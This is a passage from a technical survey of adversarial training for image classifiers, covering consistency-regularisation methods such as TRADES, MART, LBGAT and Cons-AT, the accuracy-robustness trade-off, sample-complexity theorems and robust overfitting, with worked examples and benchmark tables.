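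More recent work has looked for better targets than the network's own clean features. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* aligns a classifier's features with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from images. A target from another network cannot collapse together with the classifier, but it can still be unsuitable. Training broke down with features from common self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images, even after the weight of the alignment term was cut from 1.2 to 0.1. The paper says this is probably because those networks never learned to remove noise, so their features do not stay stable and informative when the image changes.

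Wang and colleagues question the goal of keeping features fixed more directly. They argue that adversarial training makes the decision boundary much more complicated, which can leave a network's features poorly matched to the content of images, especially those near the boundary. A penalty that forces an image and its adversarial copy to have the same features does not address this mismatch.

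## Whether agreement must lower accuracy on clean images

The robust networks described so far all misclassify more clean images than undefended networks do. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, and raising the weight of the TRADES consistency term reduced it further. Some researchers suspect that no method can avoid this loss. Their argument has three steps:

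1. For some distributions of data, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.
2. Real images resemble these distributions.
3. A stronger consistency term, which makes a classifier more robust, must therefore lower its clean accuracy.

Toy examples prove the first step, so the dispute is mainly about whether real images resemble them.

### Toy distributions with an unavoidable conflict

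Zhang and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number between 0 and 1. If the attack budget is 0.1, the label is negative from 0 to 0.1, positive from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. A classifier that follows this pattern makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack.

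No classifier can exceed 50% accuracy under attack here. The inputs 0.04 and 0.14, for example, have different labels, and the attacker can turn either into the other, so a classifier can be correct under attack on at most one of them. The same is true of every such pair.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a subtler case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and $d$ weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

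An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Their average then has mean $-0.03y$, and a classifier that relies on it is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses the sign of that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine the two advantages. A classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. For example, if a classifier has 99% clean accuracy, the best case for its robustness is that all its mistakes fall among the 5% of examples whose strong feature is misleading. It then gets 20% of that group wrong, and it has to follow the weak features to get the other 80% right.

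The attacker now reverses the weak features of the other 95% of examples and leaves the strong one alone. These examples become statistically identical to members of the misleading group with the opposite label. The classifier still follows the weak features 80% of the time, which now gives the wrong answer, so it is right on only 20% of these examples, or 19% of all examples. The limit on accuracy under attack rises to 76% if clean accuracy is 96%, and to 95% if clean accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature. The limit applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution, so more data cannot remove it.

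In both examples, the attack changes which label is most likely. Moving 0.14 to 0.09 produces an input whose true label is negative, and reversing the weak features produces one that nearly always has the other label. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) proves that, with unlimited data, ordinary and robust training have the same optimum if no permitted perturbation affects the label probabilities and the model can represent the true function. Whether the examples apply to real images therefore depends on whether a change of 8/255 can alter the most likely class of a photograph.

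### How far apart image classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested the comparison in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring distances between images of different classes. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the same measure used for the usual perturbation budget.

| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Budget |
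|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

In every row, the distance is more than twice the budget, so attackers starting from two images of different classes could not produce the same image. On the 0 to 255 scale, the closest two images of different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set differ by 54 in some pixel value, and an attacker may change each value by only 8. These figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images in the last two datasets.

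Yang and colleagues then prove that if classes are separated in this way, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. With the CIFAR-10 figures, a clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from any other. After an attack, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier's decision stays the same. The toy examples lack this separation, because Zhang and colleagues' intervals touch and Tsipras and colleagues' normal distributions overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

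Their measurements do not establish this because, as they acknowledge, the theorem concerns the whole distribution of images and they measured only finite datasets. A finite sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test, even though no accurate and robust classifier exists for that distribution. Among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two examples with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The test requires a difference of only 0.12, twice the budget of 0.06. With so many features, random points are nearly always far apart by this measure, so large distances between photographs do not show that photographs are unlike the toy example.

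Human vision is a better reason to doubt the resemblance. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers usually choose perturbations that people cannot see, so a person is a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted, in anticipation of this argument, that people score below neural networks on certain benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision shows that robustness is compatible with high accuracy, but the last few percentage points on a benchmark might still depend on brittle features.

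### Learning the classifier from a finite sample

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training has to find it from a limited number of images. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof can't be built from such a sample, because it requires knowing every possible member of each class.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a TRADES network trained at $\beta = 6$ classified 98.9% of the clean training images correctly, and about 91% of them under ten-step PGD. On test images, the figures were 84.5% and 48.6%, while an undefended network had 93.8% clean accuracy. The TRADES network was therefore both accurate and robust on its training images, and most of the loss in accuracy appeared only on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise.

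In the same experiments, a stronger consistency term did not always lower clean accuracy. As $\beta$ rose from 1 to 3 to 6, clean test accuracy went from 85.0% to 85.6% to 84.5%, while accuracy under PGD rose from 43.7% to 46.6% to 48.6%. On Restricted ImageNet, however, clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.8% to 88.9%.

If poor generalisation is the cause, ordinary remedies for it should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN with TRADES at $\beta = 3$, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 at $\beta = 6$, it raised accuracy under PGD by 3.7 points and barely changed clean accuracy. They reached similar conclusions with a second attack but did not use AutoAttack.

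Raghunathan and colleagues explain how training on correctly labelled perturbations can make a model worse. Their simplest example is a linear rule with three weights. Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, with target 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, $(0, 0, 1)$. Now add a second correctly labelled example, $(1, 1, 0)$, also with target 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong by 0.5.

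Whether this helps depends on the variances of the inputs. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, the average squared error rises from $1$ to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 9 = 2.5$. The new example was accurate, but there was too little data to determine the weights, so the learner's bias towards small weights put part of the correction on the wrong weight. A third independent example would make all the weights exact and reduce the error to zero.

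Raghunathan and colleagues draw the same lesson from fitting a curve to a staircase. With a few points, ordinary training finds a straight line that follows the overall slope. Every step of a staircase is flat, so it is correct to require the curve to be flat around each training point, but this makes the curve bend badly where there are few points. A consistency term imposes a similar requirement around each training image.

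If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10 when they added labelled images, and adding unlabelled images can reduce it too. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and began to reduce it only as the training set grew. Both findings can hold if the loss first grows and then shrinks as images are added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that this happens for small perturbations in a simple model, though Min and colleagues' experiments used only simulated data.

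Neither side has shown whether robust training on unlimited photographs would still lower accuracy on clean images. Much of the current loss comes from limited data and current training methods, so robustness does not necessarily require the loss measured for any one defence.

### Whether identical outputs are the right target

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the lower accuracy on clean images to the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same output everywhere within the budget. The paper calls this requirement local invariance and describes it as an overcorrection towards smoothness.

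Suppose a blurry image has a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog, and a small permitted change makes the chances 55% and 45%. A classifier that outputs exactly these probabilities is the best possible, but TRADES still penalises it. The KL divergence between the two predictions is about 0.005, which adds about 0.03 to the loss at $\beta = 6$. Training can reduce the total loss by making the predictions more alike, and therefore less accurate.

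The paper's alternative, self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the prediction for $x'$ with the true probabilities at $x'$ rather than at $x$. The classifier that outputs the true probabilities then has zero error even under attack, so accuracy and robustness have the same optimum. In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities for perturbed images. The paper recommends squared error in place of the KL divergence and reports that this eases the trade-off but does not remove it when training data are limited.

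This criticism matters most for ambiguous images. If a change of 8/255 leaves a clear photograph of a truck looking the same, its true class probabilities hardly change, and requiring the same output is reasonable. The criticism also applies more strongly to penalties on changes in probabilities or features than to a requirement that only the predicted class stay the same.

Waseda and colleagues also tested whether the gradient conflict between their simple feature penalty and the classification loss depends on batch size. Larger batches did not reduce the conflict, so they infer that it affects the whole data distribution. But the gradients had opposite signs for about half of the network's parameters, and two unrelated gradients would also have opposite signs about half the time. The result therefore shows that reducing one part of the loss does little to reduce the other, but it does not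 show that the two strongly conflict.

### More agreement where the network is wrong

Several methods keep a consistency term but change which images must agree, or what they must agree with. Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), introduced by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, concentrates the penalty on images that the network classifies poorly. According to the paper's abstract, adversarial examples, strictly speaking, exist only for images that the classifier gets right, but adversarial training attacks every image.

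*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, describes the experiment behind MART. The researchers selected the 13% of training images that a PGD-trained network misclassified, and an equally large sample of those it classified correctly. When they trained without attacking the misclassified images, the final robustness fell drastically, whereas leaving the correctly classified sample unattacked changed it only slightly.

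The resulting loss is

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The first two terms make up the boosted cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct class and penalises the most likely wrong class. The last term is the TRADES penalty multiplied by $1 - p_y(x)$, the total probability the network gives to the wrong classes on the clean image. The usual value of $\lambda$ is 6.

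In the earlier example, an attack changes the probabilities from $(0.70, 0.20, 0.10)$ to $(0.40, 0.50, 0.10)$, and the first class is correct. The boosted cross-entropy is $0.916 + 0.693 = 1.609$. The KL divergence is 0.208 and its weight is $6 \times 0.30 = 1.8$, so the consistency term adds 0.375, compared with 1.25 in TRADES. The weight would be 0.12 if the network had given the correct class a probability of 0.98 on the clean image, and 5.7 if that probability had been 0.05.

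MART therefore weights the consistency term most heavily where the clean prediction is least trustworthy. If the network takes a dog for a cat, the boosted cross-entropy pushes the prediction for the adversarial copy towards "dog" while the consistency term pulls it towards "cat". *A3T* (2022) similarly criticises MART for filling the space around a misclassified image with new examples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one. It instead perturbs misclassified images in a direction that lowers the loss, to reduce their influence on the decision boundary.

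### Agreement with a second network

Learnable boundary guided adversarial training (LBGAT) avoids making the robust network agree with its own clean predictions. Cui, Liu and colleagues, in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, train two networks together. One, the guide, sees only clean images, and the other sees only their adversarial copies. With $g$ for the logits of the guide and $f$ for those of the robust network, the loss is

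$$\big\| f(x') - g(x) \big\|^2 + \mathrm{CE}\big(g(x), y\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and the squared distance is an average over the logits. The robust network never sees the label directly during training. It learns the classes by copying the guide's logits, which also reflect how similar the classes are, for example that a dog is more like a cat than a truck. The first term also changes the guide, moving its decision boundary towards one that the robust network can reproduce under attack.

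Adding a separate cross-entropy loss for the robust network reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD from 57.55% to 55.50% and barely changed its clean accuracy. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the robust network should learn its decision boundary from the guide alone. Replacing the squared distance with a KL divergence also lowered robust accuracy, to 56.10%.

The table shows their AutoAttack results, at a perturbation budget of 0.031, for a WideResNet-34-10, which is much larger than ResNet-18. The last row adds the TRADES penalty, so the robust network has to agree with its own clean prediction as well as the guide's.

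| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT with the TRADES penalty, β = 6 | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

On CIFAR-100, LBGAT was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than TRADES on clean images. Its advantage was 2.1 points under PGD but only 0.2 under AutoAttack, so the two were about equally robust and the real gain was in clean accuracy. Waseda and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

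The last row shows the effect of self-agreement on clean accuracy more directly. On CIFAR-100, adding the TRADES penalty to LBGAT raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 points. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.2. The choice of target therefore strongly affects how much a consistency term lowers clean accuracy. LBGAT still had lower clean accuracy than undefended networks of the same size, which reached 95.80% on CIFAR-10 and 78.76% on CIFAR-100.

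LBGAT also requires training a second network. When Cui and colleagues made the two networks share all their weights except the batch normalisation layers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 70.03% to 64.89% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.05% to 24.02%.

### Weaker attacks near the boundary

Robust Alignment changes both the attack and the form of agreement. Wang and colleagues, who developed it, first studied boundary images, which they define as correctly classified images whose predicted class an attack can change with a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the strength of the training attack on these images. Weakening or removing the attack hardly affected final robustness, and weakening it improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other correctly classified images severely reduced robustness.

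Robust Alignment attacks images near the decision boundary with a tenth of the perturbation budget and all other images with the full budget. Its rationale is that strongly perturbed boundary images contain no pattern that the network can learn and apply to new images, so fitting them only makes the decision boundary more complicated.

The consistency term uses two randomly shifted or flipped copies of each image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their adversarial versions, $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. It applies only to correctly classified images, unlike MART's, and penalises the difference between

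$$p\big(b\,x_1' + (1-b)\,x_2'\big) \quad\text{and}\quad b\,p(x_1) + (1-b)\,p(x_2)$$

where $b$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the clean predictions are $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $b = 0.5$, the target for the blended adversarial image is $(0.7, 0.3)$. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.

Wang and colleagues show that as the budget shrinks towards zero, the term penalises second and higher derivatives of the network's output. It does not penalise a prediction that changes in a straight line between the two copies, whereas TRADES penalises any change. The two methods differ less at a realistic budget. When $b$ is close to 0 or 1, the blend is almost entirely one adversarial copy, and the term pushes the prediction for that copy towards the prediction for its clean version, much as TRADES does. Under the distribution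 Wang and colleagues use for $b$, one copy makes up at least 90% of the blend in more than a quarter of cases.

The main comparison includes Cons-AT, a related method from *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Cons-AT trains the model to make similar predictions on adversarial versions of two augmented copies of an image, so its consistency term never uses a prediction on a clean image.

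### Which gains survive AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues trained all of these methods except LBGAT in the same way. The table gives averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first for ResNet-18 and then for the larger WideResNet-28-10 (WRN).

| Training method | ResNet-18 clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | WRN clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 55.81% | 50.96% |
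| TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 57.15% | 51.88% |
| MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 46.70% | 82.78% | 58.47% | 50.89% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 53.20% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 55.71% | 50.83% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 54.55% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 58.22% | 51.76% |

On ResNet-18, MART's robust accuracy was 1.8 points higher than that of PGD adversarial training under PGD attack, but the two were level under AutoAttack, and MART's clean accuracy was five points lower. Its lead was only 0.15 points under C&W, an attack that uses the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy. MART seems mainly to have made PGD attacks that use the cross-entropy less effective.

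MART did somewhat better on harder datasets with the larger network. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy was 1.1 points higher than PGD adversarial training's under AutoAttack and 2.2 points lower on clean images. In Waseda and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, MART led by 5.4 points under AutoAttack, but their PGD-trained ResNet-18 reached only 42.42%, more than four points below the one in this table. Much of MART's lead may have come from this weaker baseline.

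Robust Alignment's lead over PGD adversarial training on ResNet-18 fell from 2.7 points under PGD to 1.2 under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. It was about as robust as TRADES on both networks, with clean accuracy 4.0 and 2.2 points higher. Although Cons-AT does not weaken any attacks, it came within 0.3 points of Robust Alignment on every AutoAttack and clean figure for ResNet-18, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On the larger network, Robust Alignment led Cons-AT by 0.9 points under AutoAttack.

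On ResNet-18, a variant of Robust Alignment that uses MART's loss terms showed the same pattern as MART. Its accuracy rose by 0.3 points under PGD but fell by 0.4 points under AutoAttack and by 4.0 points on clean images.

Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a defence that averages a network's weights over the course of training. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. PGD adversarial training with weight averaging but no consistency term reached 83.50% and 49.89%, so the full combination was 1.8 points more accurate under AutoAttack but 0.7 points less accurate on clean images.

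## How many labelled examples robust agreement needs

Papers on robust classification often assume that these defences need a lot of labelled data. *Defensive Few-shot Learning* (2019), for example, states that both ordinary and adversarially trained networks rely on many labelled images for each class. A theorem supports this claim for one simple data distribution, and experiments support it for PGD adversarial training on real images. For methods with a consistency term, the claim comes more from benchmarking habits than from evidence, because researchers nearly always evaluate these methods using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

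### One example for accuracy, more for robustness

The theorem comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their model has two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z, \qquad \|\mu\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average input of the positive class, which the learner doesn't know, and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. A typical entry of $\mu$ has magnitude about 1. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions the noise hides the signal in any single entry.

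One labelled example $(x_1, y_1)$ is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner uses $w = y_1 x_1$ as a rough estimate of $\mu$ and classifies a new input by the sign of $w^{\top} x$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most 1%. Suppose $d = 3{,}072$, every entry of $\mu$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma = 4$. About 40% of the entries of $w$ have the wrong sign, but the score sums weak evidence from all 3,072 entries, so the classifier misclassifies only about 0.04% of new inputs.

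An attacker can exploit the noise in $w$. Moving every entry of the input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the total magnitude of the entries of $w$. The noise has raised their average magnitude from 1 to about 3.3, so with $\epsilon = 0.3$ the attack removes about 0.99 per entry. The correct class's score averages only 1 per entry, so the classifier gets roughly half of the attacked inputs wrong. A classifier with $\mu$ as its weights would lose only 0.3 per entry and would almost never make a mistake. A robust classifier therefore exists in this model, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' example, but one labelled example isn't enough to find it. Averaging five reduces the error under attack to about 0.03%.

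Schmidt and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every learning algorithm. When $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, the expected robust error is almost one half, no better than guessing, if the number of labelled examples $n$ satisfies

$$n \le c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

for some constant $c$. The proof considers what the examples reveal about $\mu$. Let $m$ be the best estimate of $\mu$ from the $n$ examples. As far as the learner can tell, new positive inputs scatter around $m$ and new negative ones around $-m$. If no entry of $m$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract $m$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then scatter around zero, and no rule can tell them apart.

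With few examples, the best estimate stays close to zero. Its entries typically have size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ such entries is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times bigger. Setting the largest entry equal to $\epsilon$ gives $n \approx \epsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\log d)$ when $n$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, this is the bound above.

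A consistency term can't overcome the limit. A classifier that gives the same answers before and after the attacker's shift cannot distinguish between the two classes, so it has perfect agreement but 50% accuracy.

### How large the requirement is

The factor $\sqrt{d}/\log d$ shows how the requirement grows with image size. A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$, so the factor is $55.4/8.03 \approx 7$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, has $d = 150{,}528$, so the factor is $388/11.9 \approx 33$. The larger image has 49 times as many values, but its factor is less than five times as large.

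The bound also contains $\epsilon^2$ and an unspecified constant, so 7 and 33 are not numbers of labelled images. At $\epsilon = 1/4$, multiplying by $\epsilon^2$ reduces them to about 0.4 and 2. The budget is relative to the entries of $\mu$, which have a typical size of 1, so substituting 8/255 would be meaningless. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the extra requirement disappears for very small budgets, with one example being enough even under attack when $\epsilon$ is at most $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, or about 0.034 for $d = 3{,}072$. Above that, averaging a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples is enough, so the lower bound is nearly exact for this model.

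Robustness can require fewer examples on other distributions. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every entry of the input is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any change to an entry smaller than 1, and it can be robust after one example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed to be robust. On CIFAR-10 the layer made no significant difference.

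The number of examples needed also depends on how far apart the classes are. According to *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), robust linear classification can require a number of examples proportional to $d$ when the classes are barely far enough apart for the budget. With some more separation, the number no longer depends on $d$.

The theorem therefore does not establish how many labelled examples a neural network trained on photographs needs. It is also no reason to expect TRADES or ALP to need more labels than PGD training, since the limit is the same for every learner. The theorem covers only labelled examples, and a later theorem for the same model shows that unlabelled examples can replace nearly all of them.

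### PGD training on smaller sets

To test whether real images behave similarly, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with equal numbers of images per class. For each subset size, they reported the best result across several training budgets and network sizes. Networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than on clean images. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to see clean accuracy level off well before robust accuracy did.

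*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that clean and robust error both fell as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack was only one hundredth as strong as the signal, so the result provides little evidence about robustness at the usual perturbation budget.

With very few images, adversarial training can make a classifier less robust than ordinary training does. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for a linear classifier with fewer training examples than input dimensions. Only one entry of each input carries information about the class, and the attack changes only that entry. Suppose the classes are 12 apart in that entry and the training attack moves each example 4.5 towards the boundary. The separation falls to 3, but the noise in the other entries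 separates the few training examples as well as before. The classifier's weight on the informative entry, relative to its weight on the noise, therefore falls to a quarter of what it was.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker blacked out a two-by-two patch of the image. With enough images, adversarial training helped again. Their explanation depends on attacks that remove visible information about the class, so it doesn't show that the same effect occurs under the usual small per-pixel budget. Adversarial training can also help when data are scarce. In a toy model in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, it cancels noise that ordinary training would fit.

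### Robust overfitting

Even the full CIFAR-10 training set seems small for adversarial training. Schmidt and colleagues' network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) later showed that further training could lower robust test accuracy.

Rice and colleagues trained networks for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 and divided the learning rate by ten after passes 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% just after the first drop in the learning rate, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table compares the most robust checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the network at the end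 of training, both under PGD attack.

| Dataset and method | Budget | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD training | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 55.0% | 49.4% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
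| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, PGD training | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so clean accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. The consistency term in TRADES did not prevent this decline. Lowering the learning rate more gradually produced smoother curves, but the networks still overfitted and their best robust accuracy was lower. Wider networks were more robust overall but declined in the same way.

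A stronger attack on the training images reveals the failure of FGSM training. Robust overfitting appears only on new images, and the attack used in training is enough to reveal it.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is more severe at larger perturbation budgets such as 8/255 and relatively mild at 2/255. This fits the idea that larger budgets require more data, although the Gaussian theorem does not predict how accuracy changes during training.

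### Early stopping and the lead of TRADES

The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint instead of the last one. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 labelled training images and chose the checkpoint that was most robust on them. With a PreActResNet-18, the chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that was most robust on the test set itself.

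Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping can match the gains of virtually all the recent improvements on PGD training. TRADES originally reached 56.6% robust accuracy, 9.6 percentage points more than PGD training, but its released code stopped training one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate, when robustness peaks. When Rice and colleagues also stopped PGD training at its best checkpoint, it reached 57.7% under the same 20-step attack, on a network of similar size.

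The consistency term may still contribute to robustness, because the comparison between PGD training and TRADES used different values of weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. Rice and colleagues had used $5\times10^{-4}$, while TRADES had used $2\times10^{-4}$, and this favoured PGD training. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the settings in more than 20 papers and found them highly inconsistent. They also found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. When they retrained TRADES with better settings, it achieved the best result on the AutoAttack benchmark at the time.

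A fairer comparison uses the same settings for both methods and tests the best checkpoint of each with AutoAttack. The baselines in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* nearly meet these conditions. TRADES led PGD training on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 points on a PreActResNet-18 and 1.8 points on a WideResNet-34-10. Most of the original lead therefore came from other differences in training, but a small part seems to come from TRADES itself.

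Rice and colleagues also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalising large weights, blending pairs of images, and blanking out a square of each image (cutout). None did clearly better than early stopping alone. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, gave a significant improvement.

### Agreement between two attacked augmentations

Tack, Yu and colleagues designed Cons-AT, the method in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, specifically to prevent robust overfitting. With $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ as the attacked versions of two random augmentations of the same image, the loss is

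$$\tfrac12\big[L(f(x_1'), y) + L(f(x_2'), y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\tau(x_1')\,\|\,p_\tau(x_2')\big)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The subscript $\tau$ means that the method divides the logits by a temperature before applying softmax. Tack and colleagues set it to 0.5, which doubles the logits and changes probabilities of $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to about $(0.66, 0.24, 0.11)$. They did this because adversarially trained networks are usually less confident than ordinary ones.

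They argue that the wrong class an attack produces contains information about the image. In 77% of successful attacks, the network predicted the wrong class that had ranked highest for the clean image. An augmented image of a cat should therefore still be easy to confuse with the same wrong class as the original. Matching predictions between clean augmented copies works less well than matching them between attacked copies. With the same augmentations throughout, robust accuracy under 100-step PGD was 55.2% with no consistency term, 53.1% with agreement between clean copies and 56.4% with agreement between attacked copies.

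The most striking result was on a WideResNet-34-10 (WRN), where the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.62% to 52.36% at the end of training. The baseline had already overfitted by then, and the increase at the best checkpoints was smaller, from 51.24% to 54.08%. The table shows AutoAttack results with and without the method for this network and a PreActResNet-18 (PRN).

| Dataset, network and base method | End, without | End, with | Best checkpoint, without | Best checkpoint, with |
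|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN, PGD training | 45.62% | 52.36% | 51.24% | 54.08% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN, TRADES | 46.17% | 51.94% | 53.02% | 53.11% |
| CIFAR-10, PRN, PGD training | 40.43% | 48.57% | 47.63% | 49.05% |
| CIFAR-10, PRN, TRADES | 46.32% | 47.68% | 49.32% | 49.01% |
| CIFAR-100, PRN, PGD training | 19.85% | 24.55% | 25.38% | 25.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PRN, PGD training | 9.63% | 15.69% | 16.03% | 16.90% |

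The method greatly reduces the decline after the peak but often barely raises the peak itself. Adding it to TRADES made almost no difference at the best checkpoint. Its gain on CIFAR-100 shrank from 4.7 points to 0.1.

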